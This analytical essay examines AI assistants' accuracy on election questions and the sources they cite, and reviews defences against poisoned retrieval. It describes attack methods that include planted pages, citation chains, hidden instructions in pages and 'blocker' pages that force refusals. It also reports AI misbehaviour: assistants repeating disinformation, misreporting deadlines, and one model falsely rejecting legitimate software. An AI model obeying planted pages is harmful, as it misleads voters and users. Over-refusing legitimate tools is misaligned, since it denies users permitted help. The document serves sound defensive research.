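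A test in October, just before the vote, gave similar results. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), a story for NPR, covers this work by the consultancy Dewey Square Group for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the results. Across seven AI products, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have misled a voter into, for example, missing a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. In one case Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, so a voter who relied on them could have registered too late. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

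### Why the audits disagree

Forum AI, a start-up that tests AI models, published much worse results in May 2026. It put more than 3,100 questions on many subjects to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources.

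The 90% failure rate includes more than factual errors. An answer also failed if it leaned clearly towards one party or cited a foreign outlet under state control. If 36% had a factual error, at least 54% of all the answers failed without one. Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, a newsletter by one of the experts who worked with Forum AI, says that the tools "are wrong 90% of the time", which is easy to misread as the rate of factual errors. Some of the other failures are debatable. People disagree about what counts as slanted, and an answer about China's position on Taiwan might reasonably cite a Chinese state newspaper. In its own test with NewsGuard, NPR found that AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media at largely the same rates as ordinary search results.

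That still leaves a gap between 36% and zero. The table sets out the main tests.

| Test | When | What it asked about | Answers with factual errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Columbia University group | Early 2024 | Basics of voting | Over 50% |
| States United, first round | Autumn 2025 | Registration and election dates | 6.9% (Google), 8.2% (ChatGPT) |
| States United, second round | Jan–Feb 2026 | Basics of voting, names of candidates | 0% |
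| Forum AI | Published May 2026 | Elections in general | Nearly 36% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | June 2026 | Voting rules, including recent changes | 12% |
| Dewey Square Group | October 2026 | Voting logistics | 13.9% |

Much of the gap probably comes from differences in the questions. States United asked questions like "When is the general election in Michigan?", which has one short answer that appears on thousands of pages. De la Fuente's team included the same three states among its ten and still found errors, because it asked about problems like mismatched signatures and undated envelopes. It also picked states with new or disputed rules, so its figures are probably worse than the national average.

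Longer answers are also more likely to contain an error, even if each sentence is equally reliable. Suppose 2% of the factual claims an assistant makes are wrong. An answer with three claims then has about a 6% chance of containing an error, and an answer with twenty has about a 33% chance. Explaining how the parties differ on immigration takes many more claims than giving a date. This may partly explain Forum AI's finding that the most professional-looking answers with the strongest-looking citations were the most likely to contain buried errors.

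Forum AI also used its own AI model to grade the answers, though it built the model with advice from experts in foreign affairs and geopolitics. States United checked answers against official election sites, which an outsider can repeat more easily than a judgement by a company's private model. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company would welcome the chance to review the data behind Forum AI's report.

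The assistants' rankings vary even more from test to test than their error rates do. In Forum AI's test, Grok did worst, with an error in nearly 52% of its election answers. But *AI answers are a new vector for election disinformation* describes a test of 75 questions about the Scottish election of May 2026 in which Grok did best, with inaccuracies in about 9% of its answers. On average, 44.4% of answers in the Scottish test were at least partly wrong. ChatGPT was wrong 46.2% of the time in that test, but was the most accurate model on American voting rules a month later.

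The June and October tests are the best guide to how assistants handle practical questions about how to vote. They were recent, they used questions that voters ask, and their results were within two points of each other. Roughly one answer in eight contained outdated or incorrect information.

### Who is standing

When States United asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT left out at least one declared candidate in 88.9% of its answers. It did better on less prominent offices, giving incomplete lists in 35.7% of answers about attorney general and 28.6% of those about secretary of state, the official who runs elections in many states. Google's written summaries were incomplete about 43–44% of the time for all three offices.

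None of these answers counted as a factual error, because every candidate named was real. If nine people are running and an assistant names five, neither the voter nor a checker who goes through the answer name by name will find anything wrong, but four candidates have lost the chance to be considered. Those four are presumably the least known, who depend most on voters coming across their names.

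The timing made the task unusually hard. Arizona had at least nine candidates for governor and was still accepting new ones during the test, and every answer about that race was incomplete, compared with 44.4% of answers about Pennsylvania's. The lists would probably have been better in October, when the ballot was final, but the study ended in February. States United calls the weakness structural because assistants fetch pages only from time to time. That seems too pessimistic, since software can look up an official list as easily as a share price. The problem was that ChatGPT used other sources. Its answers about governors cited Wikipedia more than five times each on average, and hardly any answer about candidates, from either company, linked to the state's election site.

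Candidates' positions are even harder to get right. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reports on a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides, which found that leading chatbots got basic information wrong at rates as high as 48%. That figure is the top of the range, not the average.

### What happened today

Voters also want to know about events too recent for a model's training data, such as what a candidate said this morning. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, measured how well assistants keep up with the news. For two weeks in February 2026, they wrote questions from each day's BBC reports in six languages and put all 2,100 to six models, each with its own web search. Each question had five possible answers and asked for a specific detail, such as the city hosting a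 round of peace talks.

Four of the models got more than 90% right, led by Gemini 3 Flash with 95.6%. GPT-5 scored 85.0%, and the older, smaller GPT-4o mini scored 69.0%. The best systems in earlier tests of this kind scored roughly 70–80%, so an assistant can now be a quick and fairly reliable way to find out what the BBC reported a few hours ago.

These scores slightly overstate the assistants' accuracy. Real questions don't come with five options, and when the researchers removed the options for one day's questions, accuracy fell by 16–17% on average. Gemini 3 Flash had written the questions, which may have helped it, although Grok 4 was less than a point behind. BBC reports are also easy for search engines to find, while a story about a county commissioner in a small local newspaper may not be.

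More than 70% of the assistants' errors came from retrieving the wrong page or failing to find a relevant one. When the models had the right article, they almost always answered correctly. Accuracy was lowest in Hindi, at 79% compared with 89–91% in the other languages. For Hindi questions, the models cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. An Indian voter asking in Hindi may therefore get an English-language account of a local event, with different details.

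The assistants did much worse when a question contained a small mistake. The researchers changed details of real stories, as someone who half remembers a headline might, and accuracy fell from 88–96% to 19–70%. The most vulnerable model accepted the false detail 64% of the time and built an answer around it. If a voter asks why a candidate voted against a hospital bill when she actually missed the vote, an assistant may make up reasons why she opposed it.

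By contrast, assistants firmly reject election conspiracy theories. De la Fuente's team also asked leading questions about subjects such as rigged voting machines and non-citizen voting, and the six models refuted 91% of the false or misleading claims in English and affirmed only 1%. But those claims were famous, and journalists had debunked many of them at length. The models did best on specific past fraud allegations and worse on vaguer worries. Five of the six failed to refute a claim about "ballot harvesting", the collection of other people's ballots, in North Carolina. An assistant can repeat a well-known correction, but none exists for a voter's own muddled memory or a rumour that started an hour ago.

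### Whom to choose

Some assistants will recommend candidates. In NPR's test before the midterms, four of five chatbots listed people to vote for when the testers pushed them, according to Bot Mutiny. How many voters do this is unknown. Most people who want help deciding probably ask what the candidates stand for, and the answer depends on who wrote the pages the assistant finds.

When people ask an assistant about a political candidate, the information often comes from the candidate. The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026) describes Dustin Lloyd, who was running in a Democratic primary for Missouri's state legislature. Chatbots had only basic information about him and missed his focus on small businesses. After he published a question-and-answer page about himself on his campaign website, their answers connected his personal history to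 his policies. This was honest generative engine optimisation, and it left voters better informed, but the assistant was also presenting campaign material in a neutral voice.

Other sites are partisan but designed to look like local newspapers. Writing in Politico before the midterms, NewsGuard reported that chatbots cited such sites in 81 of 168 answers (48.2%) and identified a site as partisan in only one of those 81. NewsGuard chose the questions, so the 48.2% figure doesn't show how often an ordinary voter would encounter these sites. It also sells ratings of news sources to technology companies and others, and benefits if people conclude that assistants need them. But anyone can check whether an answer mentions that a site is partisan, and different questions would be unlikely to raise the rate from one in 81 to an acceptable level.

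Ordinary search results don't label these sites either, but people who search are more likely to open a site. A suspicious reader may then notice that it has no reporters and that its coverage is unusually favorable to one party.

NPR found a similar case on the Democratic side. In 19 answers, about half of those in the test, ChatGPT cited websites that promoted Democratic candidates for the House of Representatives and whose owners NPR could not identify. With so few answers, chance could have moved that share by about 15 points in either direction. Google's products avoided promoting the sites even though they had the same web to draw on, so assistants can search the web without repeating this kind of material.

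One person can have a large influence on the sources assistants cite for political questions. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) describes Washington Post tests in which chatbots cited the Ballot Brief, a site that one man controls and built with AI to influence chatbots' answers about the election. ChatGPT cited it in 22% of its election answers and Copilot in 75%. Claude at first relied on established voter guides from non-profits, but often linked to the Ballot Brief in the second round of tests. These citation counts don't show how often the assistants repeated the site's claims, but Claude's results show that an assistant's sources can change between tests.

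De la Fuente's team had found no tendency to cite partisan sites in June. Part of the reason may be that such sites were still spreading, but the questions also differed. Government pages, which made up 60% of the citations in that study, explain how to vote but not which candidate has the better housing plan. When newspapers have barely covered a local race, questions about the candidates come close to being a data void, which a partisan site can fill cheaply.

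False claims that spread late in a campaign are a separate problem because there is little time to correct them. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. It was probably AI-generated and had links to Russia. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated the video's claims. Jessica Brandt, who wrote the article and used to direct the US government's centre on foreign influence, argues that a chatbot gives such a story credibility that no social media post could.

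Asking an assistant whether the video was genuine might not have helped. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the chatbots consistently pushed back on election conspiracy theories, but most couldn't recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, including material they had made themselves.

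### Do the answers change votes?

A source cited in a chatbot's answer can change a vote only if the voter reads the answer, believes it, cares about the point and hasn't already decided. The best evidence that this can happen comes from two sets of experiments published in December 2025.

Hause Lin and colleagues, writing in *Nature*, had people talk with an AI model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a real election. Before the 2024 American presidential election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, where people may have had less fixed opinions of the candidates, the shifts among opponents were around 10 points. These effects are large compared with those researchers usually find for television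 advertisements. The models persuaded people mainly by offering factual claims and evidence, some of which were wrong.

In *Science*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested what makes a chatbot persuasive. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 models. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, which would turn a shift of 10 points into one of about 15. Telling it how to argue increased the effect by up to 27%, while tailoring the argument to the individual helped less. Packing the conversation with information was the most effective approach. According to Suzgun and colleagues' summary of the result, the methods that made the AI more persuasive also made it less accurate.

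In both sets of experiments, the researchers had told the model to change people's minds, and the participants had agreed to have a conversation with it. An ordinary assistant asked about two candidates doesn't try to persuade the voter or rebut their views over several rounds, so the effect is probably much smaller. The experiments also mostly measured opinions and intentions, and a Trump voter who warms to Harris by four points on a 100-point scale will nearly always still vote for Trump.

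The findings make planted sources more worrying in one respect. If voters are persuaded mostly by facts, a site that supplies those facts may influence them even when the assistant has no aim of its own. Nobody seems to have tested this by randomly assigning voters to receive answers based on either partisan or neutral sites, and then asking how they voted.

Without such a test, estimates of the effect on an election are mostly guesswork. Suppose that in a race with 300,000 voters, 15% ask a chatbot about the candidates, the share who told Change Research they were likely to. Suppose also that half of those 45,000 people get an answer that draws on a site promoting one side. If one in a hundred of these 22,500 people switches to that side as a result, 225 votes move and the margin changes by 450. If one in a thousand switches, the margin changes by about 45. Citation counts help estimate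 the share of people who get such answers, but the result depends just as much on the share who then switch, which nobody knows.

No study published in the month since the midterms appears to measure whether assistants' answers changed how anyone voted or kept anyone from voting. Comparing people who used a chatbot with people who didn't would be misleading, because chatbot users were younger and less likely to be undecided in the first place. The effects of wrong answers about how to vote may be easier to trace, since election offices record late registrations and rejected ballots, though those records don't include where a voter got the wrong date.

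## How can an assistant check what it retrieves?

The pages an assistant cites often don't support its answer, even when the answer is right. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, using 100 claims that fact-checkers had examined, on subjects from health to the war in Ukraine. They put each claim to ChatGPT (with GPT-4o and with GPT-5), Perplexity and Alibaba's Qwen Chat, sometimes as a person checking it and sometimes as a person who believed it. A model then split the answers into single factual statements and compared each with the cited pages. The pages supported between 74% (Qwen) and 86% (Perplexity) of the statements. When only pages from sites rated as credible were counted, the range was 72–81%, and for local subjects it was 53–67%.

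In the best-known study of AI citations, Oumi, a start-up that builds AI models, tested Google's AI Overviews for the New York Times. *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) is the company's own account. Oumi searched Google for the questions in SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of just over 4,000 hard factual questions, and was able to assess 1,609 of the overviews it got in early 2026. Of these, 91% contained the right answer, but only 39% also had sources that supported every claim. The sources supported 67% of individual claims, but an overview made about three claims on average and failed if any one of them was unsupported.

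The Times article, which appears in the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, also reports that support got worse when Google moved from its Gemini 2 model to Gemini 3. It reports that 37% of correct answers lacked full support before the change and 56% did after. Webb's breakdown shows that these are percentages of all 158 searches Oumi could compare across both models, so about 42% and 60% of correct answers lacked full support. The rise is probably too large to be chance, but it was measured on a small part of the 4,326 searches. Accuracy on the same 158 searches improved from 89% to 94%. States United later cited the 37% and 56% as "error rates", which is misleading because all of those answers were correct.

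Google objected that SimpleQA contains mistakes and doesn't reflect what people search for. Mistakes in the answer key could distort the 91% figure, but not the support figures, because Oumi measured support against the cited pages. Oumi's method is a better reason for caution. It compared each claim only with the passages Google's links pointed to, so a claim could be counted as unsupported even if another paragraph on the same page supported it. That may partly explain why Xu and colleagues found only 11% of claims in AI Overviews unsupported, while Oumi found 33%.

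Citations seem to be less reliable in long research reports. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models search the web and write reports with citations. For the leading commercial models, over 94% of the links worked and over 80% led to a relevant page, but the page supported the claim in only 39% to 77% of cases. The researchers assumed that a citation at the end of a passage covered every uncited sentence before it, which may be too strict for how the models use citations. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites two other tests. In one, citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. In the other, the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

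More searching made the citations less reliable. Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150 for two models. The share of supported claims fell from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4. Nearly all the links still worked and led to relevant pages. The researchers suspect that models mix up facts when they have too many pages to draw on.

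All of these researchers checked answers after the assistant had given them. An assistant could run similar checks before it answers, and could also check the sources themselves.

### Ratings and ownership records

The easiest check is to look up a site's reputation. Media Bias/Fact Check rates about 8,000 sites, and Vykopal's team added categories for fact-checkers, governments, academic publishers and known disinformation sites. Such lists catch sites that repeatedly publish disinformation. In answers about the war in Ukraine, the four assistants cited around 130 disinformation sources, roughly three-quarters of them linked to Russian propaganda outlets such as the Pravda network. A blocklist could have removed most of these with almost no effort.

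A supplement seller's new website won't be on any list of rated sites, though. Vykopal and colleagues left unrated sites out of their credibility scores, which is reasonable for measurement, but an assistant has to decide whether to use them. Accepting them lets in the seller's invented medical journal, while rejecting them also excludes the honest specialist whom nobody has rated yet. The researchers also warn that the ratings may carry regional or cultural bias.

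Ratings also apply to whole sites rather than individual pages, so criminals who post false customer-service numbers on university websites benefit from the university's reputation.

An assistant can get help judging a new site from the web address's registration record, which shows when someone registered it and sometimes who. A journal that claims to be long-established but has a two-month-old address deserves suspicion, as do three supposedly unrelated sites with the same owner. But owners can use privacy services to hide their names or buy an old address, and NPR couldn't find out who owned some of the campaign sites that ChatGPT cited before the midterms.

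### Sending people to the official source

For some questions, one office has the answer because it runs the process. States United argues that changes to a registration deadline appear first on American election websites because the offices that publish the deadline also administer it. The same is true of a tax allowance, a drug recall or a bank's telephone number.

Assistants can already refer people to their state's election site when they have no alternative, as ChatGPT usually did for polling places. For other voting questions, ChatGPT mentioned that site in only 33.6% of answers, and Google's written summaries in 50%. A company could presumably require the same referral for registration deadlines.

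This check is good at catching outdated rules and false phone numbers. It can't help with questions that no office answers, such as which candidate to choose or whether a new herbal extract is safe with amlodipine. Official sites also vary in quality, as States United acknowledges.

### Comparing each claim with its cited page

An assistant can also check its draft the way Oumi checked Google's overviews. The software splits the draft into claims and fetches each cited page, and a second model determines whether the page supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't address it. The assistant can then remove unsupported claims or look for better sources.

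Such a check would have caught an overview that dated the opening of the Bob Marley Museum to 1987 instead of 1986. One of its three sources gave no date, another was vague, and the third, Wikipedia, gave both years. Checking models also make mistakes, but probably few enough to be useful. People who reviewed the work of Oumi's checker on 25 accurate overviews found no false positives and about 3% false negatives.

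However, an answer can pass this check by agreeing with a page that is false. The BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a post saying he had come first among technology journalists at an invented hot-dog-eating championship in South Dakota. A day later, Google's AI ranked him first and cited the event. The post fully supported that answer, so the check would not have caught the error. The check would also miss an omission, such as the fund recommendation that left out a cheaper alternative.

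The second model should probably be different from the one that wrote the answer. In SearchGEO, the experiment with planted pages, Chen and colleagues had models rate how credible answers about consumer technology looked, from 0 to 1. When the manipulation had worked, the model that wrote the answer rated it 0.61 on average, while an outside model rated it 0.30. The two ratings were close when the manipulation had failed.

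### Testing whether sources are independent

In the earlier example, each independent page that recommended a supplement tripled the odds that it worked. Three such pages raised the chance from 10% to 75%, but three copies of one page raised it only to 25%.

An assistant usually won't know whether sites reached their view independently or copied it, and even a slight suspicion of copying should make it much less confident. Suppose an honest site recommends a supplement 60% of the time if it works and 20% of the time if it doesn't, so each independent recommendation triples the odds that it works. Suppose also that, before reading three such sites, the assistant sees a 10% chance that they all took their view from one source. Three recommendations then multiply the odds by (0.9 × 0.6³ + 0.1 × 0.6) ÷ (0.9 × 0.2³ + 0.1 × 0.2), or about 9.4 instead of 27, and the chance that the supplement works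 is 51% instead of 75%. If the assistant starts with a 50% suspicion of copying, the chance is only 30%. The drop is steep because three independent sites would all recommend a useless supplement only 8 times in 1,000, while three copies would do so 200 times in 1,000.

Software can look for copying by comparing the pages' wording, publication dates, authors and owners, and by following their citations back to the first source. A citation chain then counts as one source, however many sites it includes. Chen and colleagues argue that assistants need such checks and that instructions to the model can't replace them, but they didn't test any of these checks. A careful manipulator can also vary the wording and dates, as their team did when preparing the false pages.

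Reports that share an origin can still be reliable. If ten newspapers report a drug recall, they may all have got it from the regulator. They then count as one source, but it's the best one available, so finding the origin is more useful than counting the reports.

### Reading each page separately

An assistant normally puts all the retrieved pages into one prompt, where a single bad page can influence the whole answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method called RobustRAG to limit that influence. The model answers the question once for each page or small group of pages, using only that text, and the software then combines the answers.

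Suppose an assistant reads ten pages about a supplement separately and takes the majority answer. Eight pages lead to "unsafe" and two to "safe". If a manipulator replaces two of the eight, "unsafe" still wins by at least 6 to 4, but replacing three can produce a 5 to 5 tie. The majority is therefore secure only if fewer than three pages are replaced, whatever the planted pages contain, because each page gets one vote.

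Real answers are harder to count than votes because the same answer can be worded differently, as with "Everest" and "Mount Everest is the highest". One of the team's solutions was to count keywords across the separate answers, keep the common ones and have the model write a final answer from those. With one planted page in ten, the defence cut the attacks' highest success rate from 100% to 15%. For one set of questions about recent news, accuracy without an attack was 71%, and the researchers could guarantee a correct answer to 38% of the questions whatever anyone wrote on one of the ten pages. That guaranteed share fell as they allowed for more bad pages and reached zero at five.

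Reducing a page to keywords loses a lot of information, especially in long answers. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) keeps a separate answer for each page but uses these answers only to choose pages. A small model checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and the software finds the largest set of pages whose answers don't contradict each other. If two sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked pages, because a manipulator has to get past the search engine's own defences to rank highly. The main model then writes its answer from the full text of the chosen pages.

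The table shows how well GPT-4o mini wrote short biographies from ten pages, scored out of 100 by another model. In the attacks, one page contained instructions meant to control the answer.

| Method | No attack | Bad page ranked first | Bad page ranked last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| RobustRAG (keywords) | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

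RobustRAG made the biographies much worse even when nobody was attacking, while ReliabilityRAG made them hardly any worse. Newer models mostly resist the attack in the table without these defenses, since hidden instructions hardly ever worked in SearchGEO. But Shen and colleagues report similar trends for pages with false facts, which are the bigger problem now.

Two methods from summer 2026 look for the majority in other ways. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares small groups of pages. It represents the meaning of each group as a list of numbers, finds the tightest cluster that contains more than half of the groups, and uses the group at its centre. Ten pages, for example, make 45 pairs. If two pages are bad, 28 pairs are clean, which is a majority, but if three are bad, only 21 are clean, which is fewer than half. On one set of questions, with a fifth of the pages poisoned,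 attacks succeeded 1% of the time and accuracy was 71%.

In *RAGSentinel*, Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) feed a separate model the question with one page at a time and record how each page changes the model's internal numbers. Genuine pages tend to change them in similar ways, so the software discards pages whose effects differ from the rest. The researchers prove that only genuine pages remain if fewer than half of the retrieved pages are false and the false ones differ in this way. The second condition is a large assumption, and they acknowledge that some false pages may not meet it.

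These methods have become more accurate since 2024, but they all still need honest pages to outnumber bad ones, so they fail in a data void. Xiang and colleagues state that the honest pages must also be useful. When a page contains nothing relevant, their software has the model answer "I don't know" and leaves that page out of the count. If someone asks about a supplement that went on sale last week, eight of the ten pages may discuss blood pressure in general and be left out, so that the only two pages counted are the seller's.

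Recommendations are also hard to check because honest pages often disagree, whereas most of the tests used questions with one right answer. Seven honest reviews of password managers might recommend four different products, none more than twice. Three planted pages that all recommend the same product would then form the largest group. SearchGEO usually used three planted pages in ten results to create false agreement.

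### Declining to answer

The assistant can decline to answer if too few reliable pages exist. This is the only one of these checks that deals directly with a data void, but it is easy to overuse. Tan and colleagues point out that an assistant that refuses every question would have a very low attack success rate but be useless.

A manipulator may also want the software to refuse to answer. Tan and colleagues describe an attack in which a single planted "blocker" page makes it refuse to answer a particular question. A seller might use such a page to stop an assistant from passing on a genuine warning about a supplement.

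The wording of a refusal matters too. In late 2025, a Canadian data analyst asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. The AI Overview stated that there were no credible reports of his death, directly above a Daily Mail article reporting it. "I couldn't confirm this" would have been harmless, but the overview treated a true report as false.

When Google switched to showing only lists of links for many election searches, it was also declining to answer, and voters had to work out which link was the official one. A better refusal would report whatever the assistant could confirm and name the office or professional who can answer the question.

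### What happened when researchers added defences

Chen and colleagues tested two defences on three of the models that had done badly in SearchGEO. The first was a cautionary prompt that ranked evidence in five levels, required two or three independent sources before the model accepted a claim, and instructed it to treat every web page as potentially hostile. The second was OpenClaw, a free program that turns a model into a personal assistant with its own standing instructions and tools. The table shows attack success rates in percent.

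| Model | No defence | Cautionary prompt | OpenClaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4 | 24.6 | 34.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1 | 12.9 | 12.9 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4 | 6.1 | 13.6 |

The prompt helped all three models, but even in the best result about one attack in 16 succeeded. On Gemini 3 Flash, it reduced the success of hidden false facts from 18.2% to zero but didn't reduce the success of citation chains, which worked in 30 of 44 cases with the prompt and 29 without it. That makes sense, because a citation chain provides the three agreeing sources that the prompt requires, and requiring them to be independent helps little if the model can't tell whether they are.

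OpenClaw helped two models but made Gemini slightly worse overall. False institutions fooled Gemini in 59.1% of cases with OpenClaw, up from 27.3% without it. The researchers didn't find out which part of the program caused the increase. So a company can't assume a defence that works on one model will work on another, or on the next version of the same model.

In SearchGEO, neither Claude Sonnet 4.6 nor GPT-5.4-mini could tell the real product, OpenClaw, from fake add-ons. Claude, the most resistant model, erred toward false rejection. With clean search results, it rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons in 8 of 10 cases and gave no useful answer in any of the ten. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten clean questions sensibly, but accepted all ten invented add-ons when the researchers planted pages about them.

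Claude's false rejections seem to have depended on what the add-on would do. In four cases, the researchers changed the task to something harmless, such as summarising flight prices instead of booking flights. Claude stopped rejecting OpenClaw in all four, but gave a useful answer in only one. In small tests with another agent program and with ordinary developer tools, Claude rejected nothing legitimate, so the 80% rate shouldn't be taken as typical of Claude.

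### The case for stricter checks on consequential questions

Most questions don't need all of this checking. If an assistant gets the year of a film wrong, hardly anyone suffers, and a slow answer would be more annoying than an occasional mistake. But a wrong answer about taking hawthorn with amlodipine can put someone in hospital. The same error can reach everyone who asks, and the experiments on over-reliance suggest that few of them will catch it. The company that runs the assistant is much better placed to check the answer than they are.

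Under stricter checks, an assistant answering the supplement question might always search, starting with the drug regulator and established references on drug interactions. It would give no weight to the seller's claims about safety, and when several pages agreed, it would trace their claims to the origin. A second model would compare each sentence of the draft with its source. If the evidence was thin, the assistant would say so and suggest asking a pharmacist, which is free in many places.

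Limiting strict checks to consequential questions also limits their cost. If one question in ten is consequential and checking makes those four times as expensive to answer, the average cost per question rises by only 30%. If the extra checks cost two cents per answer and prevent one serious error in every 10,000 answers, each prevented error costs $200. These figures are invented, but a few days in hospital cost far more than $200, so the checks could be worthwhile even if they were much less effective.

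Companies can evidently treat some subjects differently from others, as Google seems to have done. On the days when it answered election searches with only links, States United's spot checks on other subjects still produced written summaries. Chen and colleagues want basic source checks for every user, including those on cheaper plans, especially for questions about health, finance and law.

The hard part is recognising which questions are consequential. "Should I take hawthorn?" clearly is, but "What is hawthorn good for?" may also come from someone about to take it. An unnecessary check costs a few cents, while a missed one may cause harm, so the software should probably treat doubtful cases as consequential.

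### The objections

The cost of checking is a stronger objection than the arithmetic above suggests. Chen and colleagues point out that a manipulator needs only a few coordinated pages, while the company has to check sources for every question. The company can save money by storing its verdict on a page and reusing it, for example when many people ask about the same supplement. But it would have to check again whenever the page changed, and stored verdicts wouldn't help with unusual questions.

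Delay seems to be a less serious problem. In Xiang and colleagues' tests on a small model, reading pages separately took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as normal. In the slowest case for short answers, an answer took 1.68 seconds instead of 0.46, and one version of the method took 14.9 seconds instead of 7.7 to write a biography. Larger models and several rounds of checking would take longer. Someone deciding whether to take a pill can wait half a minute, but companies that compete on speed may not want to make users wait that long.

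The loss of minority views worries me more, because the minority is sometimes right. Most of the models tested on voting rules in June gave Arizona's outdated deadline for confirming a ballot signature. If most pages still contain the old rule, a majority vote will confirm the mistake and discard the one page that is up to date. Preferring the newest page isn't safe either. Tan and colleagues describe an attack in which a planted page labels the correct answer as outdated and supplies an invented "latest" one. For voting rules, the election office's page should outweigh any number of others.

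Medicine often has no such office. A doctor who reports a new side effect may be the only source for months, but a lone report may also come from a crank. An assistant that read pages separately and took a vote would leave out both. It could instead give the majority view and then mention the dissenting report, with its author and date, so that the reader can at least ask a pharmacist about it.

Strict checks can also shut out new sources. Suppose 1,000 new health products go on sale and ten are fraudulent. A check that catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly rejects 5% of the honest products will stop nine frauds and about 50 honest products, so roughly five out of six rejections will be mistakes. Similarly, an assistant that uses only sites with a good rating will exclude many small local news sites because they have no rating.

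An assistant could reduce this harm by requiring less evidence to mention a product than to recommend it. For example, it could tell people that a new supplement exists and that only its seller has published anything about it, without advising anyone to take it. The honest seller would still lose some sales until someone independent had tested the product, but that seems fair when the buyer is already taking blood pressure pills.

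## Who decides which sources count, and who answers for a wrong answer?

Stricter checks on questions about health, money and voting would give the companies that run AI assistants more control over what people learn. They would have to decide which sites count as official, which are too new to trust and which dissenting doctors to mention. A company that can exclude a supplement seller's fake journal can also exclude its own critics, and in both cases the user sees only a confident answer.

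### Decisions that users can't see

In *Invisible Source Skew*, Klonick and DiResta (2026) argue that AI companies' routine product decisions are already changing what people read. Their main example is Reddit, a discussion site that assistants cite heavily. From 18 July to 7 August 2026, Reddit averaged 3.83% of ChatGPT's search citations, according to the analytics company Promptwatch. On 8 August, ChatGPT changed how it splits a question into searches, and Reddit's share began to fall. By 14–17 August it had dropped 86%, to an average of 0.52%.

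Nobody outside OpenAI knows why. An earlier drop, in September 2025, cut Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations from roughly 10% to around 2%. Analysts spent weeks trying to explain it. A leading theory was that Google had stopped letting automated tools fetch 100 search results at once. Others thought OpenAI had also rebalanced its sources on purpose.

These figures don't show that ChatGPT's answers got worse. Reddit has many first-hand accounts of illnesses and appliances, but almost anyone can post there, so citing it less might protect people from planted recommendations. The strongest part of Klonick and DiResta's case is that an outsider can't tell whether a company dropped a source to protect its users or to suit its business.

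AI assistants have kept citing Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by AI and owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, even though it appears not to have updated an article since 24 April 2026. More than 13,000 suggested corrections were waiting for review in August. One analysis estimated that Grokipedia had appeared in about 356,000 citations across AI systems, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode.

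Their third example, Google's $10 million bid for the internal records of the bankrupt airline Spirit, is weaker. The records include about 100 million emails that no other developer would have. But nobody knows how Google would use them, and they seem unlikely to affect an answer about blood pressure pills.

### What a company can adjust

Licensing deals give an AI company access to material that others may lack, but they don't guarantee a source prominence. Reddit has deals with OpenAI and Google, each reportedly worth $60–70 million, yet ChatGPT's citations of Reddit still fell sharply. An AI company also chooses how often to crawl a site for new pages and how to rank what it finds.

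Memory makes an assistant's choice of sources harder to study. ChatGPT's searches can reflect earlier chats, so a researcher with a new account may not see the sources that a long-standing user gets. Advertising gives companies another reason to favour some answers. In summer 2026 OpenAI announced that advertisers could buy space in ChatGPT across Europe. In the test that Shryock described, even clearly labelled drug adverts changed models' treatment choices.

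Google also decides whether to show an AI answer at all. Aral and colleagues got one for 67% of their queries in the United States in 2025 and for none in France.

A company's most direct control over which sources its assistant uses is through the model's standing instructions. In February 2025, users found that the instructions for xAI's assistant, Grok, included an order to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, who then led engineering at xAI, publicly confirmed this and blamed an employee who hadn't asked permission. xAI removed the line. In May 2025, Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed another unauthorised change and started publishing Grok's instructions.

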